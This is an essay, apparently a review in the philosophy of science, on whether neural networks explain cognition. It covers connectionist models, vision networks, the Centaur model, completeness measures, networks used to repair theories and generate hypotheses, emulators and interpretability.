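The dispute began with networks of a few hundred units, which psychologists in the 1980s called connectionist models. Earlier computer models of thought followed explicit rules, so a reader of a logic program could point to the step that turned "if p then q" into "not p, or q". Green (2001), in *Scientific Models, Connectionist Networks, and Cognitive Science*, describes a network that learned 80% of the standard transformations in logic and then carried out the other 20% correctly without further training. No part of the network corresponded to any one transformation.

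In 1991 Michael McCloskey concluded in *Networks and Theories* that such networks are neither theories of cognition nor simulations of theories, though they may help people develop theories. According to Green, McCloskey compared them to the animals that psychologists study in place of humans. Experimenters know a network's structure exactly and can damage it in ways they may not damage a person. Green replies that we can generalize from rats to people because the two share much of their physiology and evolutionary history, and that nobody has shown a comparable similarity between networks and people. Green adds that running a network is a long calculation whose result could not have been different, rather than a real experiment. The same is true of Schelling's segregation model, yet people learned something from running it.

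Mark Seidenberg gave a more ambitious answer in *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory* (1993), which distinguishes two uses of networks. Psychologists can use a network as a statistical tool, to implement an existing theory or analyse a complicated set of data. Or they can take from networks a few general principles that apply in many domains, and use these to explain particular findings.

Seidenberg borrowed the distinction between descriptive and explanatory theories from Noam Chomsky. In 1965 Chomsky had called a grammar descriptively adequate if it captures what speakers of a language know. An explanatory theory also has to account for how children arrive at that grammar from the speech they hear. In Seidenberg's version, quoted by Goldsmith (1998) in *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing*, psychologists develop a descriptive theory around the data from particular experiments, and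 it may well predict new results. An explanatory theory relies on "a small set of concepts that are independently motivated", meaning there are reasons to accept them apart from the phenomenon being explained.

For example, Seidenberg and James McClelland trained a network in 1989 to pronounce written English words. The usual theory held that readers use two processes, one that applies spelling rules to words such as "mint" and another that looks up exceptions such as "pint". The network pronounced both kinds of word with a single set of weights and no stored dictionary. Its training also links two known facts, that people read common words more easily than rare ones and regular words more easily than exceptions. Each encounter with "mint" or "hint" moves the weights towards one pronunciation of the ending, and each encounter with "pint" moves them towards the other, so an exception is hard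 mainly when it is rare. The learning rule was not designed for reading, and researchers were using it for many other tasks.

### Units that stand for nothing in particular

Green, in *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?*, asks what justifies each part of a connectionist model. Mendel could not see genes, but he postulated each one to account for a particular trait. But there is probably no particular reason why a network contains, say, unit 123, and the network would probably work about as well without it.

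Green imagines a historian who trains a network on the economic and political conditions before a large number of uprisings. The network gives the correct outcome for each, from revolution to suppressed revolt. It has exactly 72 units between its inputs and outputs. The historian can't conclude that revolutions involve 72 of anything, since 70 units might have worked just as well, and can't say what any of the units stands for. Green thinks the historian has learned very little about revolution. The historian could more safely claim only that some network of this general sort is at work, but Green thinks that claim is too weak to have much scientific value.

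Green sees one solution, which is to treat the units as neurons. But in 1986 Francis Crick and Chisato Asanuma listed several differences between the two. The most important is that a unit can excite some units and inhibit others. Few neurons in the mammalian brain do both, but the networks seem to depend on units that do.

Goldsmith replies that Green misidentifies the theory. Scientists put forward theories and use networks to develop and test them. The terms of the theory are more abstract properties that many different networks share, rather than the units.

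Goldsmith's example is a 1993 study by David Plaut and Tim Shallice of deep dyslexia, a reading disorder caused by brain damage. Patients make both errors of meaning, such as reading "river" as "ocean", and visual errors, such as reading "cat" as "cot". An earlier network had produced the same combination when researchers damaged it. Plaut and Shallice varied the architecture, the training procedure and even the definition of the task, and the combination persisted. In every version, the network's activity settled into a stable pattern, called an attractor, for the meaning of each familiar word. Activity that starts near an attractor drifts into it, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Damage moves the edges of the bowls, so the activity for one word can settle into the attractor for another that looks similar or has a similar meaning.

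I think this answers the question about unit 123. Its purpose doesn't matter, because the unit is not part of the explanation. Green's historian could also build many networks and find out what the successful ones share. If the networks predicted revolutions only when they could carry information about unrest from one year to the next, that would suggest that revolutions depend on unrest in earlier years, though somebody would still have to look for that dependence in the archives. Similarly, Plaut and Shallice had only a how-possibly explanation of deep dyslexia, because their networks could not show that brains have attractors for words.

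### Networks trained to see

The idea is now best known from the study of the ventral visual stream, a chain of brain areas that people and monkeys use to recognize objects. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues reported that networks optimized to recognize objects in pictures, not to resemble a brain, could predict the activity of neurons late in this chain. The better a network was at recognition, the better it predicted that activity.

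Rosa Cao and Yamins argue that the resemblance arises because recognizing an elephant from any angle and in any light is so hard that few mechanisms can do it. Evolution and experience have pushed brains towards this ability, and gradient descent pushes networks towards it, so the two will tend to arrive at similar mechanisms. Biologists give a similar explanation for why sharks and dolphins, which are only distantly related, have similar shapes: few shapes move quickly through water. They don't need to trace how either animal's body grows to explain this.

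The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte still wants to know how a network transforms an image from layer to layer, but warns that we may have to accept "mechanisms that elude a concise mathematical description and an intuitive understanding".

Researchers can test this kind of explanation by changing one feature of a network's design or training at a time. In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner describe a study in which Leo Kozachkov and colleagues trained networks to hold items in memory over a delay. Some of the networks had connections whose strength changed briefly after use, as it does in the brain, and others did not. Both kinds withstood distractions, but the networks with changeable connections worked better after losing some of their connections, and their activity was closer to that of the primate prefrontal cortex. This suggests what temporary changes in the brain's connections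 might be for.

Some comparisons are less informative. In 2021 Chengxu Zhuang and colleagues found that networks trained on pictures without any labels predicted the responses of neurons in the ventral stream about as well as networks trained to name objects. This helps the view in one respect, since infants don't learn to see from huge sets of labelled photographs. But it also leaves unclear which of the two tasks, if either, shaped the brain. The match may be due to something both kinds of network share, such as their architecture or the pictures themselves.

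### How researchers score the match

To compare a network with a brain, researchers show both the same pictures. They record how strongly a neuron fires at each picture and how active each unit is in one layer of the network. As Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, explain, they connect the two by linear regression, which finds the weighted sum of the units that best matches the neuron:

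predicted firing = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ to xₙ are the activities of the units. Researchers choose b and the weights using some of the pictures, then predict the neuron's firing for the pictures they held back. The score is the correlation between the predicted and recorded firing. It is 1 if the two always rise and fall in proportion, and 0 if they have no linear relation. The researchers repeat this for each neuron and average the scores.

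A network can get a high score and still differ greatly from the brain. Regression can give a weight of zero to any unit that doesn't help predict the neuron's activity, so the score can be 1 even if only one unit in a thousand tracks the neuron and the other 999 do things that no brain does.

The choice of pictures matters too. Suppose a neuron fires 10 times a second at anything shaped like an elephant and twice a second at anything shaped like a cat. A unit in the network has an activity, x, of 1 for elephant skin and 0 for cat fur. In ordinary photographs, elephant shapes come with elephant skin, so the formula 2 + 8x predicts the neuron's firing rate perfectly, even for new photographs. If researchers show a cat with the skin of an elephant, the formula predicts 10 times a second, but the neuron fires twice a second.

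Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures of this kind in 2018. People mostly went by shape, while standard networks mostly went by texture. In 2022 Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues cited this and other mismatches between networks and the results of psychological experiments to argue that vision researchers had paid too little attention to how people see. They concluded that we can't yet learn from the networks what procedure human vision follows.

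Geirhos's team also found that a network of the same design came to rely on shape when they trained it on pictures with misleading textures. The mismatch therefore came from the training pictures, not the architecture, and studying how networks are made can reveal such causes. But children don't grow up seeing such pictures, so the finding doesn't explain why people rely on shape.

Kaplan and Craver's requirement that a model's variables correspond to components of the real mechanism is hard to meet for other reasons. Nobody thinks a network has the right number of units, and networks are usually trained by backpropagation, which sends errors backwards through the layers, something no neuron is known to do. The most promising correspondence is between successive layers and successive areas of the ventral stream. Sexton and Love tested it in 2022 by translating recorded brain activity into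 activity in a network and letting the network finish the classification. Even activity from early areas produced the right behavior only when they fed it into a late layer. If early layers performed the same function as early areas, feeding that activity into an early layer should have worked too.

Colaço and colleagues, including Craver, reply that every model leaves things out and contains some false assumptions, so a mismatch is a problem only if it concerns a feature that the modeller claims the brain has. On this view, Sexton and Love's result counts against people who match layers to areas one by one, but not against networks as models of vision in general. This seems fair as long as modellers say in advance which features they mean. If they decide afterwards, they can exclude any feature that turns out not to match, and Green's complaint about weak claims would apply to them.

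### Whether better prediction costs understanding

Chirimuuta (2020) argues in *Prediction Versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* that neuroscientists have been giving up understanding for better predictions. Chirimuuta adopts a standard from physics, by which a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can tell roughly what follows from it without exact calculations.

A 1986 model of the motor cortex meets this standard. It assumes that each neuron has a preferred direction of movement, and adds up these directions, weighted by how strongly each neuron fires. If a neuron that prefers "down" fires at 20 and one that prefers "left" fires at 10, the arm should move about 27 degrees to the left of straight down. Anyone can see that more firing from the second neuron would pull the movement further left. The model falsely assumes that the preferred directions are evenly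 spread, but researchers used it for nearly three decades to turn brain activity into movements of a cursor or robotic limb.

More recently, David Sussillo and colleagues trained a recurrent network to do the same job. It was faster and more accurate than the best conventional method they compared it with, and it handled day-to-day changes in the neurons better. But the researchers could not say, even roughly, how firing relates to the speed of the intended movement. Chirimuuta finds the same trend in research on vision. In 2016 a team trained a network on the responses of retinal cells to 25 minutes of film. Even when the film was random flicker, like the snow on an untuned television, the network predicted the cells' responses to natural scenes fairly well, which older, simpler models had failed to do.

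Chirimuuta doubts that better tools for reading networks will remove the trade-off. Even if somebody wrote out the function inside such a network, it would have too many terms for anyone to see at a glance what changing one of them would do. The network also doesn't show why neurons compute this function rather than another. For the older models of vision, there was at least a possible reason, that the function was an efficient way to encode what the eye receives.

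These networks differ from the ones Cao and Yamins have in mind because researchers fitted them directly to recordings of neurons, and chose them because they can approximate almost any function. Since the training task was to copy the neurons, it can't explain why the neurons behave as they do. A network trained to recognize objects at least offers a candidate answer to Chirimuuta's question, which is that object recognition requires the function. Chirimuuta sets networks that represent the ventral stream apart from the main argument, but thinks the trade-off still applies to some of that work.

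Crook and Kästner answer that Chirimuuta conflates how easy a model is to understand with how much it helps us understand the brain. In their example, a quantity equals 0.8 times one factor, plus 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 times four others. One researcher just adds the first two factors, and understands this model perfectly. Another has the full model but always forgets the fifth factor. If every factor is 10, the true value is 27, the first researcher gets 20, and the second gets 26. Crook and Kästner conclude that the second researcher understands the phenomenon better, despite understanding the model less well.

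The example shows that the trade-off is avoidable, but the second researcher still knows what four of the five factors do, which is much more than Sussillo's team knew about their network. Crook and Kästner accept that whether complicated models deepen our understanding is an empirical question. They expect scientists to combine what they learn from networks with other evidence. For vision, that would mean keeping the idea that the brain builds complex features from simple ones and dropping the networks' preference for texture.

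Some of the disagreement arises because people ask different questions. Colaço and colleagues call the unqualified question of whether these networks explain the visual system "ill-posed". They want anyone who asks it to specify what counts as an explanation, what about vision needs explaining, which features of the network explain it, how much those features explain, how much of the explanation has to be intelligible, and to whom. Cao and Yamins mainly want to know why the visual system has the kind of mechanism it has, while Bowers wants to know how people tell a cat from an elephant. A network could help answer the first question even if it recognizes objects differently from people, but that difference would make it weaker evidence about why the human visual system is as it is.

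### Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced Centaur, which predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and collected data from 160 experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. They wrote out each participant's session as text, including the instructions and every choice in order. Then they froze Llama's parameters, added about 100 million new ones, and trained the new ones using only the errors in predicting human choices.

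For participants who were not in its training data, Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice the person made, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for models that psychologists had designed for particular kinds of task. It beat the specialized models in all but one experiment. It also did well when the researchers changed the task. Its training data contained a decision game about spaceships, and it could predict choices in a version about magic carpets. The training data also included gambling tasks with two options, and many with more than three, but none with exactly three. On a three-option task, Centaur gave the person's choice a typical probability of 66%, compared with 38% for a specialized model fitted to a two-option task.

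Binz and colleagues call Centaur a step towards a unified theory of cognition, and say the next step is to translate the model into such a theory. *Not Even Wrong* argues that Centaur leads away from such a theory, towards a model of behavior without cognition. One of its reasons is that a network like Centaur could probably learn to reproduce patterns that no serious theory of memory allows, such as memories that become easier to recall as time passes, or better recall for longer lists of words.

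Binz and colleagues did test Centaur on an artificial agent as well as on people. In a set of economic games, it predicted people's responses with 64% accuracy and the agent's with 35%. This shows that the finished model is specific to people, as one would expect after training it on people, but it doesn't answer the objection, which concerns what the same network would have learned from other data.

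Critics have also found human limits that Centaur lacks. O'Grady (2025) reports complaints that it can recall far more digits than people can and responds with superhuman reaction times. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers, who had criticized the vision networks, and colleagues argue that the model lacks the most basic constraints on human cognition and behaves in wildly implausible ways when an experimenter makes simple changes or gives absurd instructions. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), from Zhejiang University, also identifies understanding instructions as Centaur's fundamental limitation. Centaur can make good predictions without relying on the instructions, because its input includes the participant's earlier choices. Someone who has picked the left-hand slot machine nine times in a row will probably pick it again, whatever the experimenter said at the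 start.

By Seidenberg's standard, Centaur is a descriptive model even if the critics are wrong about its behavior. The vision networks learned to recognize objects, and their resemblance to the brain was an additional finding. Centaur learned to copy human choices, so its training does not explain why people choose as they do.

The best evidence that training gave Centaur more than that comes from brain scans, which were not in its training data. Binz and colleagues used scans of 94 people playing a decision game. They fitted a regression from the network's internal activity to each person's brain activity in two blocks of the scan and tested it on a third. Centaur's activity predicted the scans better than Llama's, and much better than the variables of a conventional cognitive model. The advantage over the cognitive model is less impressive because a large network gives the regression many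 more variables to work with. Llama is a fairer comparison because it is about the same size as Centaur. But in scans of five people reading sentences, Centaur's advantage over Llama was only 0.007 in correlation, and barely distinguishable from zero.

McCloskey thought networks might help people develop theories, and Binz and colleagues give a good example. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated it positively. The team prompted another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices. It generated the rule that people pick the product with more positive ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. This rule fitted the choices better than the three in the original study. On a measure of misfit that penalizes extra parameters, it scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5, so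 the rule still missed a pattern in the choices.

The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the two-step rule did not. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. For example, if only the most reliable expert likes product A and the two least reliable like B, counting ratings gives A one point and B two. The two-step rule always favours B here because the counts aren't tied. If each expert instead counts half as much as the next more reliable one, A gets 1 and B gets 0.375. Someone who gives 30% weight to the first score and 70% to the second gets 1 for A and 0.86 for B, and so leans towards A. When the team replaced the two-step rule with a weighted average like this, the misfit fell to 71.7, about the same as Centaur's. They used Centaur only to find out which choices the two-step rule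 should have predicted.

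## What an unopened predictor gives a scientist

Binz and colleagues improved their rule about product choices without looking inside Centaur. Some psychologists, economists and philosophers think this is a good way to use networks in general. On their view, a network can help scientists find an explanation even if it doesn't explain anything itself. Scientists can use its accuracy to find out how much a theory misses, and where, or to get ideas for a new theory. They can also use a network to save computing time.

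### How much there is to explain

A theory's error means little until we know how small the error could have been. Anyone who could predict from past prices whether a stock will rise, and be right 55% of the time, would be doing very well. The same score for predicting which way the Earth will move would be terrible, because the positions and masses of the Sun and planets settle the matter almost completely. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, use this contrast to introduce a measure they call completeness:

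completeness = (baseline error − theory's error) / (baseline error − best attainable error)

The baseline is a naive rule, such as guessing at random. The best attainable error is the error of the best possible prediction rule that uses the same inputs. This error is usually above zero, since two people facing the same choice may choose differently. If the baseline error is 100, the theory's error is 40 and the best attainable error is 20, the theory has removed 60 of the 80 removable points, which makes it 75% complete.

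Fudenberg and colleagues estimated the best attainable error with a lookup table, which contains no theory. Suppose 200 people each say how much a certain lottery ticket is worth to them. The table uses the average of 180 answers to predict the other 20. With enough answers for every ticket, no rule based only on the ticket can predict better.

They applied this method to cumulative prospect theory, on which people judge gains and losses from a reference point and give distorted weights to probabilities. The theory was 95% complete in predicting how people value lotteries. Its mean squared error was 67.38, but nearly all of that came from differences that the description of the lottery could not predict. The best model they tested of the mistakes people make when trying to produce random sequences was only 24% complete. A researcher who wants to predict much better how people value lotteries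 needs new inputs, such as facts about the person. For random sequences, the model still misses a large pattern in the existing inputs.

A lookup table doesn't work when the same input hardly ever occurs twice, as with photographs or medical records. Researchers can then use a network's error in place of the best attainable error, but this overstates a theory's completeness if a better predictor exists. Suppose the 20 in the example is a network's error, and a better predictor could reach 10. The theory has then removed 60 of 90 points, so it is 67% complete, not 75%. A theory with an error of 15 would even beat the network, and would score 85/80, or 106%.

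Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, used a network in this way. They collected 93,460 decisions in 2,416 simple two-player games, where each player picks one of two options and the payoffs depend on both picks. The standard theory, Nash equilibrium, assumes that each player makes the best reply to the other's choice. It was 22% complete, while a model that allowed for limited reasoning, random mistakes and dislike of risk was 82% complete. Both scores are measured against the network, so they should be lower if some other predictor could beat it.

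A high completeness score doesn't make a theory explanatory, since the network scores 100% when it is the benchmark. A theory can also score highly because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything, and Roberts and Pashler criticized good fits for this reason. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore pairs completeness with a measure of how much a theory rules out. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) goes further and scores a theory across the full range of parameter values it allows, so the theory loses points if many of those values fit badly.

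### Where a theory goes wrong

Scientists usually find out where a theory needs improvement by looking for the largest gaps between its predictions and the data. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, argue that this method fails in very large data sets because the largest gaps are mostly noise. If 100 people answer each of 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and a theory correctly predicts an even split every time, the typical gap will be 5 percentage points, but with so many questions a few gaps will reach nearly 20 points by chance. A real error of 10 points in the theory would be hard to notice among them.

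Agrawal and colleagues compare the theory with a network instead. If the noise is independent of the theory, then on average

(data − theory)² = (truth − theory)² + noise variance.

Replacing the data with a network's predictions removes the noise but adds the network's own errors. A network learns from many similar cases, so with enough data its errors become smaller than the noise. In practice nobody knows exactly when that happens. Agrawal and colleagues assumed that the errors were smaller than the noise once the network predicted better than the theory.

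They tried this on the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a driverless car should kill when it can't save everyone. They used about 15 million decisions between two groups of pedestrians. Their theory gave each type of character a value and added penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. It had 22 parameters, while the network had more than 3,000.

The largest gap between the theory and the data was in a dilemma between killing four people and killing a dog and three cats. According to the records, 99.4% of 649 participants chose to kill the people, but the theory predicted 11.5%. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% of participants chose to kill the people. Chance is very unlikely to explain so large a difference, so something probably went wrong with the data for this dilemma. The network predicted 16.8%, close to the theory, so a scientist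 comparing the theory with the network instead of the data would not have wasted time on this dilemma.

The largest gaps between the theory and the network were more useful. They came from dilemmas in which a person was crossing illegally and an animal legally. In one of these, the theory predicted that 70% of participants would kill the person. The network predicted 27%, and the true figure was 30%. The theory was wrong because it added the penalty for swerving to the penalty for crossing illegally, and together they outweighed the person's higher value. The team added a principle that people come before animals, whatever the signal shows. After four rounds of these repairs, the theory's accuracy had risen from 75.6% to 76.8%, the same as the network's.

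The repaired theory is 100% complete when measured against the network, with coin-flipping as the baseline. Agrawal and colleagues also report an accuracy of 80.4% for a lookup table, which is too high because they tested the table on the same decisions they used to build it. The theory is 88% complete when measured against the table. Its real completeness should lie between 88% and 100%.

The researchers then ran three experiments with new participants to check patterns they had found during the repairs. In the first, people chose between a dog and a human, and they saved criminals 11% to 28% less often than they saved other humans. Because the researchers set the type of human themselves, the experiment, rather than the network, provides evidence for the kind of what-if claim that Woodward requires of an explanation.

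Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, did something similar for choices between gambles. They collected decisions on 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier data set, then trained a series of networks, gradually dropping assumptions from classic theories. The first network multiplied the utility of each payoff by its probability and added up the results, as in expected utility theory, but it could learn any utility curve. It correctly predicted the more popular gamble in 81.4% of pairs. A network that could also distort the probabilities, as in prospect theory, reached 82.3%, and one without these restrictions reached 84.8%.

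The biggest improvement came when the researchers let the network's valuation of one gamble depend on the other. No adjustment to the curves in prospect theory could have produced that improvement, so the comparison showed that the assumption to give up was that people value each gamble separately. This result is compatible with prospect theory's completeness score of 95%, because people in the study that produced that score valued one lottery at a time. Fudenberg and colleagues stress that completeness depends on the experiments chosen.

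Peterson and colleagues built a theory they call a "mixture of theories" by looking at the problems where the older theories' predictions were worst compared with the unrestricted network's. It has two curves for usefulness, one of which gives losses extra weight, and two ways of weighting probabilities. How it mixes these depends on both gambles. If every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other, the theory assumes a fixed chance that people pick the worse one. It predicted new choices about as well as the unrestricted network. Two small networks still set the mix, but the highest payoff, the lowest payoff and the spread of payoffs largely indicate which usefulness curve applies. Peterson and colleagues call the result a descriptive theory, and expect that people will have to turn it into an account of how the mind works.

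Part of what the network learned may have had little to do with how people weigh risks. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) compared these online choices with laboratory choices. When one gamble was clearly better, the online choices were closer to an even split. A network trained on laboratory data had a mean squared error of 0.028 on the online choices. The error fell to 0.015 when Thomas and colleagues assumed that some online participants were guessing and the rest chose less consistently than laboratory participants. They conclude that this noise accounts for more than half of the difference between the data sets. The fixed chance of picking the worse gamble might partly describe careless clicking, since a network averages out noise that varies from problem to problem but learns noise that pushes all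 the answers in the same direction.

Zhu and colleagues guarded against this better, because they looked for evidence of a different kind. The older models of their games assumed that a player is equally prone to mistakes in every game. If option A is better than option B by an expected amount d, these models give the chance of choosing A as

1 / (1 + e^(−ηd)),

where η is the player's precision. When d is 2, a player with a precision of 1 chooses A 88% of the time, and one with a precision of 0.2 does so 60% of the time. Zhu and colleagues let a small network set this precision separately for each game, along with the precision that players expect of their opponents. Completeness rose to 96%. They then built an index of how complicated a game is, using features such as the number of steps of reasoning it requires. In a second experiment, people took longer over the more complicated games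 and felt less sure of their answers. Both correlations were weak, at 0.23 and 0.24, but the researchers had not fitted the index to either response times or confidence.

### Leads that need their own evidence

Eamon Duede generalizes from such cases with an old distinction in the philosophy of science between how scientists arrive at a claim and how they justify it. If the only reason to believe a claim is that a network produced it, opacity matters because nobody can examine the reasoning. If researchers only use the network to decide where to look, they can justify what they find by the usual standards of their field. Duede thinks philosophers have concentrated on the first situation and neglected the second.

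Duede's first case is from mathematics. Knots have geometric and algebraic properties, and mathematicians suspected the two were connected but couldn't say how. In 2021 a team trained a network to predict an algebraic property, the signature, from a list of geometric ones. The network was right about 78% of the time, which convinced them that a connection existed. They measured how strongly the prediction responded to each input and found that it depended mostly on three of them. From these three they defined a new quantity, the natural slope, and guessed how it related to the signature. They found counterexamples, corrected the guess, and proved the corrected version. The proof doesn't mention the network, and its validity doesn't depend on how the team arrived at the guess.

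Duede argues that the team did not open the network when they measured its response to each input, because the inputs were never hidden and the team could have found the important ones by training networks on different combinations of them.

In the second case, from 2018, researchers divided the ground into small blocks and trained a network to predict which blocks would have an aftershock after a large earthquake. If we pick one block that had an aftershock and one that didn't, the network ranks them correctly 85% of the time, compared with 58% for the best existing theory and 50% for guessing. The researchers then compared the network's forecasts with quantities geophysicists already knew how to calculate. Three measures of stress, which the existing theory had not used, accounted for nearly all the variation in the forecasts.

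This case is less clear-cut than the knot case, where a proof settles the matter. The three measures of stress summarize the network's forecasts, but that alone doesn't show that the stresses they measure trigger aftershocks. Duede answers that geophysicists can judge the revised theory by its predictions and by whether it agrees with known physics. That is right, but until they do, the theory has no more support as an explanation than the forecasts do.

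*Model Explanation versus Model-Induced Explanation*, by Lawler and Sullivan, draws a related distinction for scientific models in general. In a model explanation, the core of the model's content is also the core of the explanation. In a model-induced explanation, building or using the model is a decisive part of arriving at the explanation, but the explanation need not mention the model. One of their examples is a species of sparrow whose feathers vary from pale to dark. A model from game theory shows that birds can avoid fights by using feather colour to signal status, and that this strategy is stable. The signalling strategy, not the model, explains the variation.

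The theorem about knots fits the second definition, but the network contributed less to it than the game-theory model did to the explanation of the sparrows' feathers. Someone who works through that model learns why the strategy is stable. The mathematicians learned from the network that a connection existed and which quantities were involved, but they had to find the reason themselves.

A predictor can give scientists a lead that is hard to follow because nobody can say what it is. Ludwig and Mullainathan faced this problem in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024) with a network that predicts whether a judge will jail a defendant before trial. Given only the defendant's mug shot, the network accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation in the judges' decisions. Judges jailed the quarter of defendants with the highest predicted risk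 of jail 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. The difference between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes was only 4.8 points. Age, sex, race and the facial features that psychologists had already studied accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in the network's predictions.

To find out what else the network was using, Ludwig and Mullainathan had a program gradually alter a mug shot until the predicted chance of jail rose or fell as far as possible. This gave them pairs of artificial faces that differed in little besides that prediction. They paid members of the public to guess which face the network rated as more likely to be jailed, because they themselves might have seen whatever they expected to see. With feedback, the guesses improved from barely better than chance to nearly 70% correct, and many people then described the same difference,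 that some faces looked well-groomed and others unkempt. The researchers made new pairs that didn't differ in grooming, and this time people noticed that some faces were fuller or heavier.

Judges released well-groomed and heavy-faced defendants more often. Ludwig and Mullainathan say that establishing whether either feature causes the decision is beyond the scope of their article. However, they ran an experiment in which ordinary people played the judge and saw randomly altered faces. These people also chose to jail the less well-groomed and less heavy-faced defendants more often. This suggests that appearance can affect such decisions, but the participants were not judges and their decisions were hypothetical.

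### Standing in for a slow simulation

Sometimes scientists have a good theory, but its consequences take too long to calculate. They can then run a simulation for a sample of settings, train a network to reproduce the results, and use that network, called an emulator, in place of the simulation. The cosmologists' network that Meskhidze describes is an emulator.

Suppose one run of a simulation takes ten hours, and a researcher wants to compare a million combinations of settings with observations. Simulating them all would take more than a thousand years on one computer. A thousand runs to train an emulator would take about four days on a hundred computers. If the emulator then takes a thousandth of a second per combination, it can evaluate all million in about 17 minutes.

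Emulators are easier to check than networks trained on observations, because the researcher can run the simulation again. They can also learn from conditions missing from the observations. A table of the Sun's planets can't show how a planet's period depends on the mass of its star, but in a simulation the researcher can set that mass to any value. An emulator trained on simulated stars between half and twice the Sun's mass could learn the dependence within that range. It might be wrong about a star of five solar masses, but the researcher could find the error by running the simulation once.

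An emulator can't explain more than its simulation does, and some simulations explain little. Lawler and Sullivan quote the philosopher Alisa Bokulich on braided rivers, which split into many shifting channels. The most detailed simulations predict these rivers best, but they are so complex that they give "very little insight into why the patterns emerge as they do". A fast emulator might help a little, since a researcher could change one setting at a time and see which settings affect the channels.

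A network trained to imitate a model can also become more accurate than the model if it is then trained on real data. One of the laboratory data sets that Thomas and colleagues used covered only 150 choice problems, too few to train a network from scratch. They first trained a network on a large set of artificial choices from BEAST, a psychological model of how people choose between gambles, and then on the real choices. On laboratory problems left out of its training, the network's mean squared error was 0.0053, compared with 0.0098 for BEAST. Because the network was more accurate, researchers could use it to look for BEAST's mistakes.

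### Whether easy prediction draws effort away from theory

None of these uses explains why a relation holds. Researchers still had to notice that the misjudged dilemmas all involved a choice between people and animals, and to prove the theorem about knots. So the division of labour works only if scientists keep looking for explanations once they have a network that predicts well.

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) warn that AI tools can give scientists an illusion of explanatory depth, in which they think they understand something in more detail than they do. A scientist whose model predicts a phenomenon with 97% accuracy may feel that they understand it, even if the model bears little relation to what produces the phenomenon. Messeri and Crockett also warn of "monocultures of knowing", in which questions that suit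 AI tools crowd out the rest. Scientists might then mistake the hypotheses they can test with AI for all the hypotheses there are.

Their evidence is mostly indirect. In the experiments they cite, people who looked up explanations on the internet overestimated their own knowledge, and so did students who answered test questions using AI. Scientists may be more careful within their own field. As a precedent for monocultures, they mention that when psychologists moved their studies online, questionnaires became more common and measurements of behaviour rarer. They don't argue that scientists should never use AI.

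Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, examined the use of AI in 41.3 million papers from the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. But papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than other papers, and the scientists who followed them up engaged with one another 22% less. The best predictor of where scientists used AI was the amount of data available.

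This fits the worry about monocultures but isn't strong evidence for it. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total. Hao and colleagues compared samples of AI papers with samples of other papers, and papers using a new tool that works best where data are plentiful would cover a narrower range of topics even if the tool drew nobody away from other topics. Their definition of AI also includes older statistical methods such as principal component analysis, which few people would say replace theory.

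*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) is more favourable, finding that papers using AI score higher on two measures of novelty and two of citations, although the results depend heavily on how researchers use it. Work that adapts AI to the problems of a field does especially well on one of the novelty measures and on citations. These results are compatible with those of Hao and colleagues, because papers using AI can be individually more original than average and still cluster around fewer topics as a group.

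Neither study measures how much effort goes into theory. A field could concentrate on a few topics and explain them well, or spread over many and only predict. A direct test of the objection would count the papers that propose or test an explanation in a field before and after a good predictor became available. The teams that repaired theories of moral judgment, gambling and games show that a predictor can lead to more theoretical work, but they had set out to improve theories. The risk is probably greatest where most users need only a prediction. For example, a chemist designing a drug can take a protein's shape from a network without asking why the protein folds that way.

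## Getting a law or a mechanism out of a trained network

Some scientists want more from a network than a list of cases that their theory gets wrong. They think a network becomes explanatory once somebody opens it and extracts something people can state. Physicists have extracted formulas, psychologists have extracted strategies for making choices, and biologists have looked for features such as protein binding sites. After opening the network, researchers face the harder task of finding something short enough to use and showing that it is true of the world as well as of the network.

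### A complete trace

Engineers can print every parameter of a trained network and follow the arithmetic from input to output. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that this already explains the output by the ordinary standards of the philosophy of science. One of their examples is an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms by breast density, a risk factor for cancer. In clinical use it agreed with expert radiologists 90% of the time. To explain why it put an image in a particular class, we list the pixel values, all the weights, and the rule that the most probable class wins, and deduce the result. The weights serve as the laws in Hempel and Oppenheim's model of explanation. We could also describe the network as Craver and the other new mechanists describe a cell, with units and layers as the parts and signalling as their activity.

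Erasmus and colleagues add that an explanation is still an explanation when it gets longer. If ten detailed laws together imply a simpler law, we can replace the simple law with the ten and the deduction remains valid, though it is harder to understand. They define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand.

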